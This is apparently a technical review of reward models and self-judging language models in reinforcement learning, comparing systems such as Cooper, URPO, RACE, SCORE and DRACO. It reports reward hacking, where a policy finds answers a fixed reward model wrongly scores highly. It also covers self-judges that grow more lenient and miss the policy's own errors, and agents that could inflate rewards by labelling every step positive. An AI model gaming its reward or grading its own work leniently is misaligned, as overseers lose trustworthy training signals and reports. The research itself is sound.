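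A sixth reward model kept the true reward's exact ranking but squeezed the scores together, giving a variance of 0.111. It raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation partly reflects the sixth model, which Razin and colleagues built to be both accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

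Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and can start to fall. In a test with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its scores the most but did not bring a higher true reward. The best of the four reward models varied from policy to policy.

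### Checking the policy's own answers against people

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used human judges to measure how well a reward model scores a policy's own answers. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they trained ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality on StackExchange questions, then ran PPO on the pairings. Past a certain point, a better reward model or starting policy no longer improved the final policy.

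To find out why, they collected answers to 1,000 questions from the best and fifth-best policies. Annotators with expertise in computer science, who could use search engines, chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy had written it. The best reward model scored the same pairs. The paper's abstract gives a 35% disagreement rate between the model and the annotators, but its description of the experiment gives about 40%. An appendix reports 60.5% agreement, which supports the higher figure.

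Much of this disagreement is ordinary reward model error. The same appendix appears to put the reward model's accuracy on standard test pairs at 66.1%, though two of its column headings seem to be swapped. On that reading, the reward model got 34% of standard pairs wrong, and its error rate was only about 6 points higher on the policies' own answers. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, since InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other on 27% of pairs.

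Larger models did not close the gap. With a 70-billion-parameter starting network, accuracy on standard pairs rose to 67.6%, but agreement on the policies' answers stayed at 60.4%.

Lu and colleagues then looked for the prompts where these errors would do the most harm. Their measure, SEAM, uses bad answers that the reward model scores above a good one. It weights the size of each error by the probability that the policy would write that answer. In the most effective version, GPT-4 wrote 30 deliberately worse answers per prompt. Removing the worst 20% of prompts improved the trained policy by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference.

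The least effective version created bad answers by altering text until it fooled the reward model. The policy would almost never write such text, so the reward model's errors on that text had little effect. But SEAM uses the policy's probabilities from before reinforcement learning, and answers that are rare at that stage can become common later.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

A fixed reward model is trained on answers from an early policy and then scores answers from a later one. Suppose one in 10,000 early answers contains a phrase that the reward model overrates. The labellers probably never see one of these answers, so no label corrects the error. But whenever the policy writes the phrase, training makes the phrase more likely, until most answers contain it. The reward model now makes many more mistakes, even though it hasn't changed, because the policy more often writes the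 kind of answer that the reward model scores wrongly.

Fresh human labels would help, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, tried to avoid collecting them. After an ordinary PPO run, they sampled ten answers per prompt from the trained policy and grouped them by meaning. If at least half the answers had the same meaning, they made a new pair with one of those as the winner and one of the other answers as the loser. They added these pairs to the human data, retrained the reward model, and used it to train a new policy.

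Human raters preferred the new policy's answers 57.4% of the time over those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. With 805 prompts, this difference could be due to chance. The new labels were also noisy, as only 59% matched those of the simulated annotator used as the standard.

Hong and colleagues had a better source of labels, because a program can check answers to mathematics problems. Their program was right 96% of the time when it accepted a solution, but it rejected 37% of correct solutions, often because it could not extract an answer from an unusual format. It can therefore supply reliable examples of correct solutions, but using it to score the policy would penalize many correct ones. For this reason, Cooper uses the program to help train the reward model and uses the reward model to score the policy.

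At each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions per problem. The reward model is given the correct answer and scores the solutions, and GRPO updates the policy. The program then picks a correct solution, and an assistant language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. Once the program confirms that the rewrite is wrong, the two solutions form a new training pair for the reward model. The policy and the reward model keep separate weights throughout.

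Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with using the program alone and with using the same reward model without updates. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. (For the Qwen policy with a fixed reward model, the paper prints an average of 38.9%, which doesn't match its own scores.)

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
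| --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Checking program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, accuracy on one benchmark began to collapse at around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1, because the policy had found answers that the reward model wrongly scored highly. With Cooper, which updates the reward model, the training reward stayed near 0.5. Yet the updated reward model's accuracy on a standard test stayed at about 89.7%, almost the same as the fixed model's 89.4%. The difference didn't show up there because the test didn't include the answers the policy had learned to exploit.

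This is strong evidence against keeping that reward model fixed in that set-up, but the KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.001), and a stronger penalty or an earlier stop might also have prevented the collapse. Cooper scored only about half a point higher than the checking program alone on each policy, a small gain for training a second model.

Most tasks have no such program. Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, instead trains the reward model on pairs made from the reward model's own scores, with the policy's last-layer vectors as extra input. The policy already computes these vectors, which cover every token of the prompt and answer, when it generates text or is trained.

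The two models don't need to match in size or family. Vectors from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model on held-out preferences from 72.3% to 77.4%, almost as high as with a Llama policy of the reward model's own size. Before the reward model was trained to use them, the Qwen policy's vectors lowered its accuracy to 68.3%.

R2M also raised the win rate on summaries of Reddit posts from 75.3% to 81.6%. Two simpler ways of updating the reward model lowered the win rate. Further training on preference data before reinforcement learning reduced it to 67.3%, and updating only the output layer during reinforcement learning reduced it to 66.9%. Huang and colleagues point out that the output-layer version learns from the original reward model's scores. R2M recalculates the scores with the policy's latest vectors before each update,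 so the new pairs contain some new information.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

Developers can also update the reward by changing the instructions to a judge whose weights stay fixed. These instructions are often a *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an answer. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write better rubrics as the policy improves. In their system, RACE, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model alternates between answering prompts and writing rubrics, so the two roles share all their weights. A separate, frozen Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters scores the answers, so the model does not judge its own.

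Chen and colleagues started with an existing design that switches between the two roles on a fixed schedule. At step 200, all eight answers got the same score on 32% of prompts. That share fell to 27% before rising to 44% at step 1,000. When all the scores for a prompt are equal, the reward variance is zero, so every advantage in GRPO is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

When a prompt's eight answers get nearly the same score, RACE checks whether the answers themselves are nearly the same. If they are, it skips the prompt. Otherwise, it treats the rubric as the cause and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When too many groups have uniformly high scores, the model switches to writing rubrics. It writes eight candidate rubrics for a stored prompt, and the judge scores the two stored answers under each one. A candidate's reward is the new gap between the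 two scores divided by the old gap, limited to between −1 and 1.

Suppose the old rubric gave the two answers 0.80 and 0.70. A new rubric that gives them 0.78 and 0.70 receives a reward of 0.8, while one that reverses their order with the same gap receives −0.8. This encourages wider gaps in the old order, even if that order was wrong. If all eight answers had the same score, a tie-breaking rule picks the pair, and the model can be rewarded for preferring an arbitrary answer.

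Even so, the rubrics improved. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge can identify the better answer, the small judge scored 49.2% with RACE's rubrics and 46.0% with those from EvoLM, the fixed-schedule system. GPT-5.4 also scored higher with RACE's rubrics (65.7% versus 63.4%), so the gain did not come only from fitting the rubrics to the small judge.

The policies trained with these rewards differed less. After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks and EvoLM 71.3%. Fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 gave 71.0%, and a fixed ordinary reward model gave 63.5%. A system that trained both roles jointly reached 68.6%, less than the 70.1% from fixed rubrics written by an untrained copy of the 8-billion-parameter model. Changing the rubrics during training is therefore not enough to improve the policy. The timing seems to matter, because RACE fell to 71.3% when it switched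 roles on a fixed schedule.

Rubrics can also pass knowledge from the larger model to the smaller judge. During training, the share of criteria that named a specific expected value rose from 10% to 18%. Such criteria let the judge check facts it couldn't verify on its own, much as the correct answers do in Cooper. But in RACE the expected values come from the same weights as the policy's answers. If those weights contain the wrong year for the bridge, the rubric may require that year and the judge will reward it.

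## Can one model be trained as both policy and judge?

RACE left the scoring to a separate frozen judge. A self-judging model scores its own answers with the same weights that training updates. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried to train shared layers for both jobs but failed, which they blamed on a shortage of labels. Several groups have since trained one model in both roles, starting by turning judging into a text task.

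### Judging as a text task

A generative reward model writes its scores as text. Given a question, some candidate answers and an instruction to score each one, it writes a line of scores, often after some reasoning. The same output layer can therefore produce both answers and scores, without adding a new layer that starts from random weights.

Reinforcement learning then needs only a reward for each piece of text. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, and it can check a verdict by comparing the scores with a ranking that labellers have already made. Suppose the model judges the same pair of answers eight times, and six verdicts favour the answer that the labellers preferred. If the reward is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, GRPO gives each right verdict an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the text of the right verdicts more likely,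 including any reasoning that led to them.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) is an early example of training one model as both policy and judge. The model repeatedly writes several answers to a prompt, scores them when prompted to act as a judge, and trains to prefer the answers it scored higher. Later that year, Wu and colleagues pointed out that progress can stall when the model's judging falls behind its answering. Their method, Meta-Rewarding, adds a third role in which the model evaluates its own verdicts, and uses the results to train its judging.

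The extra signal in Meta-Rewarding still comes from the model itself. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge needs outside preference data, and that without it the model may learn to exploit the flaws in its own scoring.

### How URPO trains both roles

URPO (Unified Reward & Policy Optimization) mixes three kinds of data in each batch and trains on all of them with GRPO.

The first kind is problems with known answers, about 105,000 in mathematics and 14,000 in coding. The model solves them and a program checks the results. The second is preference data from five public collections, where each question has two or more answers and a known ranking. The model acts as the judge for these. The third is 180,000 open-ended instructions with no reference answer. The model answers these and scores its own answers.

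For the preference data, the reward is Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose the known ranking is A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the model gives A 8 points, B 6, C 7 and D 3. Four answers make six pairs, and the model orders all of them correctly except B and C, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. A tied pair counts as zero, so equal scores for B and C would give 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing the order at random also adds zero on average, so a model that can order a pair correctly more than half the time gets a higher average τ by ranking the two answers than by tying them.

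For an open-ended instruction, the model writes eight answers. It then receives all eight in one judging prompt and writes a score for each, and these scores become the rewards in GRPO. Each answer can run to 4,096 tokens, so the judging prompt may contain almost 33,000 tokens of answers. Only the answers receive these rewards, so the model learns to judge from the preference data alone.

Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the model can't raise its reward by grading every answer more generously. Favouring one style of answer over another would still have an effect.

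τ depends only on the order of the scores, which is less helpful because GRPO also uses the gaps between them. Suppose four answers get scores of 9, 8, 3 and 2. Under the usual GRPO formula, the second-best answer has an advantage of 0.82. If the scores are 9, 4, 2 and 1 instead, its advantage is 0, although the order and τ are the same. The judging reward therefore doesn't favour either set of gaps, even though GRPO pushes up the probability of the second-best answer only with the first set.

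Lu, Wang and colleagues leave out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps. At 256 prompts per step, the model trains on 25,600 checkable problems and preference rankings before it scores any of its own answers for training. URPO also sets the KL penalty to zero. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) separates the roles more sharply by training the model only to judge before training it to generate answers.

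### Results against a separate judge

The main comparison is with a separate generative reward model, which Lu, Wang and colleagues trained on the same preference data and then froze. They used it to train a policy with GRPO on the reasoning problems and the open-ended instructions. AlpacaEval measures instruction following, with GPT-4o as the judge. The mathematics average covers six sets of problems.

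| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned first | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, extra pretraining | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO scored 2.5 to 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval from all four starting models. The mathematics result is less consistent. The 3-point lead comes from one starting model, and the two methods are practically equal on Qwen3. The Llama row uses a version with additional training on reasoning data, because training collapsed when it started from ordinary Llama 3.1.

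In both pipelines a program scores the mathematics answers, so URPO's lead there can't come from more accurate rewards for mathematics. When the team trained a model only on preference rankings and checkable problems, without using its own scores as rewards, it reached 35.03 in mathematics. That was already most of URPO's gain over the 32.66 reached with a separate judge. Practice at judging answers may therefore help a model solve problems. This is the auxiliary-task effect again, though Ziegler and colleagues had hoped that answering would help with judging. The comparison isn't clean, because the baseline policy also spent part of its training on open-ended instructions.

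Those instructions strongly affect the AlpacaEval score. Without them, the score fell to 31.43, about 10 points below the untrained base model's 41.61. With them, and with the model scoring its own answers, it rose to 44.84. The separate judge raised it only to 42.24, and a conventional reward model with a single numerical output lowered it to 36.40.

URPO trains its policy on preference data and keeps updating its judge, whereas the baseline does neither and uses a frozen judge. Either difference could explain URPO's better scores, and neither requires shared weights. A better control would train two copies of the base model on URPO's data mixture, then use one to generate answers and the other to score them. If that pair did as well as URPO, the remaining reasons to use one model would be memory savings and simplicity.

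*SERL* (2025) also trains one model as actor and judge, and gives evidence that training the judging role helps. Removing the reward for judging lowered performance on all three of its tasks, and removing the reward for answering lowered it further.

### How good is URPO's judge?

Lu, Wang and colleagues tested judging on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two answers. The table gives the average score for each training mixture on Qwen2.5-7B.

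| Training data | RewardBench |
| --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 57.22 |
| Reasoning and open-ended, no preference data | 62.39 |
| Preference only (the separate judge) | 83.55 |
| Preference and open-ended | 84.70 |
| Preference and reasoning | 85.15 |
| Preference and reasoning, 2 to 1 | 85.31 |

Without preference data, the score is only about 5 points above the untrained base model's. Lu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a base model can't become a reliable judge from its own scores alone, and the result supports this, at least at this size. They don't give AlpacaEval or mathematics scores for this run, so it is unclear how much the poor judge harmed the policy.

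The abstract cites 85.15 as evidence that URPO produces a better judge than the separate reward model it replaces. The run that produced this figure contained no open-ended instructions, so the model never trained on its own scores. The figure therefore measures how well a model can learn to judge from labels alongside reasoning problems, but not whether the judge stays accurate once the policy starts learning from its scores.

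The run with preference data and open-ended instructions is more informative. Its RewardBench score of 84.70 is still above the separate judge's 83.55, so the model could still judge well after training on its own scores. That run's training data included no reasoning problems, though, and its mathematics average was only 28.58. The paper gives no RewardBench score for the main model, which trained on all three kinds of data in equal parts. RewardBench is also a fixed test, so it can miss the kind of error that Cooper's fixed reward model made on its policy's newest answers.

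Lu, Wang and colleagues also credit the reasoning problems with improving the judge, because the model trained with them scored 85.15 overall on RewardBench, compared with 83.55 for the judge trained on preferences alone. The scores by category make this doubtful. In the reasoning category, the model trained with reasoning problems scored lower than the preference-only judge, 84.88 to 86.84. Nearly all of the overall gain came from a category of difficult chat questions, where the score rose from 63.82 to 73.68. Adding open-ended instructions instead of reasoning problems raised the score in that category almost as much, to 71.71.

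### The same design in a large production model

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, describes a similar arrangement. DeepSeek still uses rules or test cases where they can check an answer. For tasks that are hard to verify, it has replaced scalar reward models, which output a single number, with the policy itself. The policy acts as a generative reward model, using data with rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. DeepSeek did this while training the specialist models that it later merged.

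DeepSeek argues that this design lets the judge use all of the policy's reasoning ability, which should make its scores robust. It also argues that the judge needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations, because the model can reason from these to new cases. If that is right, it addresses the 2019 problem, since the judge doesn't need as many labels as the policy has episodes. GPT-2 could hardly have reasoned about a rubric in 2019, but a modern model can often apply one before being trained as a judge.

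DeepSeek's V4 report has no ablation against a separate judge, and its description of the method gives neither the judge's accuracy nor the number of annotations. V4's benchmark results show that the design is workable in a very large training run, but DeepSeek changed the architecture and much of the training at the same time, so the results can't show whether a second model would have judged better. A separate judge of the same size would require storing another 1.6 trillion weights.

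### Rewards for judging without preference labels

URPO and DeepSeek-V4 both use some human annotations. In two other systems from 2026, the policy scores its own outputs without any preference labels, so each system needs another way to improve the judge.

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, train a model to search for evidence and write long research reports. Such reports have no reference answer. In their system, SCORE, one set of weights acts as an evaluator and a solver. The evaluator picks the criteria and their weights, the solver writes eight reports per query, and the evaluator scores them. A report's reward is

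R = a · (1 + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ)

where a is a score for the report's validity, sⱼ its score on criterion j and wⱼ that criterion's weight. Because a multiplies everything else, a report with a validity of 0 gets no reward, however well it does on the criteria. The system also sets the reward to zero if the evaluator hasn't searched enough to verify the report.

The evaluator's reward is the similarity between the conclusions of the eight reports, averaged over the batch. A program compares the words in each pair of conclusions, giving rarer words more weight. Zhu and colleagues reason that good criteria lead the solver to stable results. They describe the similarity as a measure of reproducibility, not correctness, and eight reports can agree on the same mistake. The reward trains only the evaluator's choice of criteria, so nothing directly rewards it for scoring a report accurately.

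Zhu and colleagues tested SCORE with two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in two search systems. On DeepResearchBench, it raised the overall score in all four combinations, by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The share of valid citations rose too, in one case from 36% to 66%. On overall score, SCORE led direct preference optimisation by 3.9 points in one combination but by about half a point or less in the other three. Ordinary GRPO was a much weaker baseline and lowered the score in three of the four combinations.

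SCORE's method is also less self-contained than the term "self-evolving" suggests, because it relies on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Every five steps, GPT-5.2 adjusts which criteria the evaluator may choose and how thoroughly it must search, based on the solver's recent performance. GPT-5.2 also grades the final reports on both of the study's benchmarks, so the policy may have learned partly to write reports that GPT-5.2 scores highly. Training lasted only 50 to 120 steps and was sensitive to the number of reports per query, with no real improvement at three and collapse at ten.

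The other system, Self-Guide, is for agents that need many steps to finish a task, such as finding a product in a simulated web shop. The environment usually gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no indication of which steps helped. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, have the model write a short assessment of its progress before each action, ending in a label of positive, neutral or negative. The model reads the assessment when it chooses the action. Later in training the labels also become rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the total for an episode is

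R = R_env + λ · (sum of the label rewards)

where R_env is the reward from the environment and λ sets how much the labels count.

These labels lack the protection that URPO gets from subtracting the group mean. Episodes in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, can last 50 steps. With λ at 1, an agent that succeeds in ten steps and labels them all positive gets 1 for succeeding and 1 for its labels, for a total of 2. An agent that wanders for 50 steps, fails, and labels every step positive gets 5. GRPO would make the second episode more likely, including its labels.

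For this reason, Wang and colleagues change λ during training. It is 0 for the first 40 steps, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns to 0 by step 80. During the first 40 steps, the assessments affect the agent's actions but not its reward, so only success at the task shapes the assessments. From step 80, the reward again comes only from the environment.

In an ablation with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the web shop, ordinary GRPO succeeded 32.0% of the time. Success rose to 49.2% when the model wrote assessments that weren't used as rewards, and to 56.3% with the full schedule. Setting λ to 1 from the start gave only 39.7%, so using the label rewards early was worse than not using them at all. Leaving out the final decline of λ to 0 gave 53.2%.

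Across three models and three benchmarks, the full method beat GRPO by an average of 12.3 points in success rate. Having the model write assessments before it acts accounts for 8.2 of those points, about two-thirds of the gain, and doesn't require a self-judging reward. The reward from the labels accounts for the other 4.1.

The assessments improved during training. When Wang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and gave it assessments from later and later checkpoints, its performance improved. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate the assessments of a 32-billion-parameter model worked less well. The smaller model learned to imitate them, but using its assessments as a reward made reinforcement learning unstable. Wang and colleagues think that assessments learned from a fixed set of episodes don't suit the new situations a policy encounters as it changes.

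### Sharing only the job of writing rubrics

A more cautious design lets the policy write the grading criteria but has a frozen model apply them. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to reward the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The policy solves a mathematics problem several times. With a different prompt, it then reads each solution and writes a list of criteria for good reasoning, each with a score. A separate, frozen verifier checks which solutions meet which criteria.

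A criterion is valid if the correlation between meeting it and being correct, according to the answer key, is above 0.2. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct and four meet a criterion. If three of the four that meet it are correct, the correlation is 0.5, so the criterion is valid. If only two are correct, the correlation is 0, and the system ignores the criterion. It also ignores any criterion that every solution meets. The model's reward for writing rubrics is the share of its criteria that are valid, plus a point for correct formatting.

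The reward for a solution is 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus between 0 and 1 for the reasoning. A correct solution therefore gets at least 1 and an incorrect one at most 0. Bad rubrics can change the ranking among correct solutions but can't put a wrong answer above a right one, whereas Self-Guide has no limit that prevents this.

With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, this system, called RLCER, outscored training with only a correctness reward on six of seven benchmarks, and its average gain over all seven was 1.3 points. With the 4-billion-parameter version, the average gain was 0.9 points. These gains are small; the 2.7-point gain on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, amounts to less than one problem.

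Sheng and colleagues also removed the reward for right answers and kept only the reward for reasoning. Accuracy still rose during training, while random rewards led to a sudden drop. They take this as evidence that the model can supervise its own reasoning. But they still used the answer key to decide which criteria were valid, so information about the right answers reached the policy.

In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the joint system RLCER scored 68.6%, below the 70.1% from rubrics that an untrained copy of the model wrote. This is limited evidence against joint training, because all of the shortfall comes from one benchmark. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, RLCER scored 69.1% and the untrained copy's rubrics 84.3%. On the other seven benchmarks combined, RLCER was slightly ahead, at 68.5% to 68.1%. The comparison also used mixed prompts, including dialogue, whereas RLCER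 depends on known answers.

EvoLM needs no answer key. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, alternate between 50 steps of training the policy and 50 of training the same weights to write rubrics, while a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies them. A good rubric makes the judge score the better of two answers higher, so the system needs pairs in which one answer is known to be better. It makes these pairs in three ways:

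- It pairs a current answer with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, and treats the current one as better.
- The model guesses which question an answer was responding to and then answers the guessed question. The original answer counts as better, because it addresses the real question.
- The model answers once with a rubric in view and once without, and the first counts as better.

The reward for a rubric is 0.7 times the gap between the better answer's score and the other's, plus 0.3 if the judge can read the rubric's format. If the better answer gets 0.8 and the other 0.5, the reward is 0.21 + 0.3 = 0.51. The labels need no human annotation, but they are assumptions. If the policy gets worse for a while, the first method trains the rubric writer to write rubrics that score the worse answers higher.

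After 500 policy updates, EvoLM averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks. Training with rubrics from GPT-4.1 gave 66.7%, and with rubrics from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, 67.5%. Training with a conventional reward model gave 59.7%, even though that model had scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2. This fits the earlier evidence that accuracy on a fixed benchmark poorly predicts how well a reward model trains a particular policy.

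### Has any of this solved the 2019 data problem?

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues ran at least 33 policy episodes for every label. The table compares how the later systems train the model as a judge, and how much of this training they do per answer or step of policy training.

| System | What scores the answers | Training signal for the judging role | Amount of judging data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
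| URPO | The policy | Preference rankings | 1 verdict per 2 answers |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy | Rubric data and a few human annotations | Not published |
| SCORE | The policy | Similar conclusions across reports | 1 rubric per 8 reports, or per 512 |
| Self-Guide | The policy | Task success and its own labels | 1 label per action |
| RLCER | A frozen verifier | The answer key | 1 rubric per solution |
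| EvoLM | A frozen judge | Pairs of its own answers | 1 step per policy step |
| RACE | A frozen judge | Its own answers with similar scores | About 1 step per 2 policy steps |

URPO offers the most direct solution by fixing the share of preference data in each batch, so training on judging can't fall behind in the number of updates. This requires enough preference labels, which have become more plentiful since 2019, partly because language models now produce many of them. UltraFeedback, one of URPO's five collections, contains AI-generated preferences, although the paper emphasizes human annotation. GRPO also gets more from each label by sampling eight verdicts per ranking.

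RLCER solves the problem for tasks with known answers. Sheng and colleagues have about 17,000 mathematics problems, and they can use the answer key to evaluate any number of new criteria for each one. The model writes one rubric for every solution, so the two roles have equal amounts of data.

EvoLM and Self-Guide also have as much judging data as they need, but they replace human labels with weaker signals, namely whether an output was written later or belongs to a successful episode. They therefore lack reliable information, and adding more examples doesn't fix that.

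SCORE doesn't remove the imbalance at all. Its published algorithm samples one rubric for a whole batch of 64 queries, or 512 reports, but its main text describes one rubric per query, which would be one for every eight reports. The imbalance may do little harm because training is so short and because GPT-5.2, an external model, limits the choice of criteria.

Equal amounts of data still leave the problem of conflicting gradients. Zhu and colleagues analyse training on shared weights mathematically. If the policy's loss is L_s and the evaluator's loss is L_e, they show that alternating small updates change the weights by approximately

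−η_s · ∇(L_s + αL_e + λ · KL)

on average, where η_s is the step size for the policy, λ the strength of the KL penalty and α the evaluator's step size divided by the policy's. Taking turns is therefore nearly the same as training on a weighted sum of the two losses, and the step sizes set the weights. The result says nothing about whether the two gradients agree, so a step that lowers the sum can still make the model a worse judge.

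*EvoRubrics* (2026) avoids this conflict by giving the policy and the rubric writer separate adapters on one underlying model. At each step, the policy writes a set of answers, the rubric writer writes a set of rubrics, and a judge model scores every answer under every rubric. GRPO then updates each adapter with its own reward. Training the policy can't overwrite what the rubric writer has learned, and the two roles still need only one copy of the large model.

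## What can go wrong when a model scores its own answers?

In a self-judging model without separate adapters, every update to the policy also changes the judge. As a result, the judge may miss the same errors that the policy makes, rate its own text too highly, or drift in its scoring standard during training. The policy may also more easily learn what the judge rewards.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a policy gets 20% of questions wrong. A judge that misses a fifth of those errors accepts wrong answers to 4% of the questions. A judge that has learned the same falsehoods as the policy and misses four-fifths of the errors accepts wrong answers to 16%. Both judges might do equally well on another model's answers, so a standard benchmark wouldn't reveal the difference.

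In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared an outside judge with a policy that judged itself on the same tasks. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for things like music and payments. The judge wrote criteria for each task and checked every attempt against them. In one run the judge was GPT-5.4, with its weights fixed. In another the policy judged itself, which cut the cost of judging from $1,607 to $316. A third run used AppWorld's own tests as the reward instead.

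| Source of reward | AppWorld, standard tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks | Bank customer service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| AppWorld's tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Frozen GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| The policy itself | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% |

Training with GPT-5.4 as the judge scored 4.2 points higher on the standard tasks than training with the policy as its own judge, and the two were about level on the rest. Shared weights don't necessarily explain the gap, because GPT-5.4 also wrote better rubrics. When the policy merged suggested criteria into a final list, it kept an average of 15.3 per task, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5.4, and fewer of the policy's criteria separated good attempts from bad ones. The self-judging run slightly beat the run rewarded by tests, but the test-rewarded run lacked DRACO's method for crediting individual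 steps.

Gandhi and colleagues gave the judging prompts from the GPT-5.4 run to the policy as it was one step earlier. Over 60,689 verdicts, the policy agreed with GPT-5.4 89.4% of the time, while a judge that passed everything would have agreed 72.0% of the time. When the two disagreed, the policy was usually more lenient. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed.

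Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that is lenient toward every model's answers. To tell these apart, the policy would also have to judge another model's attempts. GPT-5.4 can also be wrong. The argument for correlated error is sound, but the measurements supporting it are therefore indirect.

Leniency can be at least partly fixed. In the self-judging run in the table, the policy reasoned before each verdict and scored every attempt three times, and a criterion counted as met only if it passed all three times. Without these changes, the success rate on the standard tasks was 79.3%.

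### Does a model prefer its own text?

A model may prefer its own answers to another model's because they are better, so a measurement of self-preference has to control for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this by comparing the model's preferences with those of outside judges. If a model preferred its own answers in 70% of comparisons and the outside judges preferred them in 62%, only the remaining 8 points would count as bias. The study found that the style of the answers and the tested model's post-training data both affect the size of the bias. The outside judges were also language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3), so any taste they share with the tested model would count as quality.

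Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of style by having models judge selections instead of written text. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and for each judge's severity. When selections were labelled, the judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

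Much of this bias may cancel out in training. When all the answers in a group come from the same policy, as in URPO, GRPO removes any bonus that the judge gives equally to all of them. The bias matters when a group mixes the policy's answers with another model's. It would also matter if the judge gave higher scores to its own most typical answers, which neither study tests.

### A standard that slides

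Suppose a policy's answers meet 70 of every 100 criteria throughout training. Early on, the judge passes all 70 and also wrongly passes 22% of the other 30, so the measured pass rate is 76.6%. Later it wrongly passes 35% of them, which raises the measured rate to 80.5%, so the reward has gone up by about 4 points even though the answers are no better.

In the replay by Gandhi and colleagues, the policy marked as passed some of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as failed. That share rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last. The policy's judging became more lenient even though it had trained only to complete tasks, never on its own verdicts.

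Another possible explanation is that the remaining failures were harder to spot, since the share of criteria that GPT-5.4 failed fell from 31.5% to 23.8% over the same period. Having the untrained model grade the late attempts would show how much of the change came from the judge.

A lenient judge, which wrongly passes some criteria, can rank a worse attempt above a better one. If attempt A fails two criteria and attempt B fails one, a judge that misses both of A's failures but catches B's will rank A higher. Gandhi and colleagues consider leniency a fairly mild fault because a wrongly passed criterion narrows the spread of scores within a group without reordering the attempts, but this holds only for a single criterion, not for the total score.

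Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list two problems with training a reward model and a policy together, and consider both tractable. One is that each model shapes the other's data. If the reward model overrates some feature, the policy produces more of it, so it becomes more common in the data sent for feedback. Features that the reward model underrates disappear. Once the policy no longer produces alternatives, labellers have little to compare the overrated answers with, so the error becomes hard to correct.

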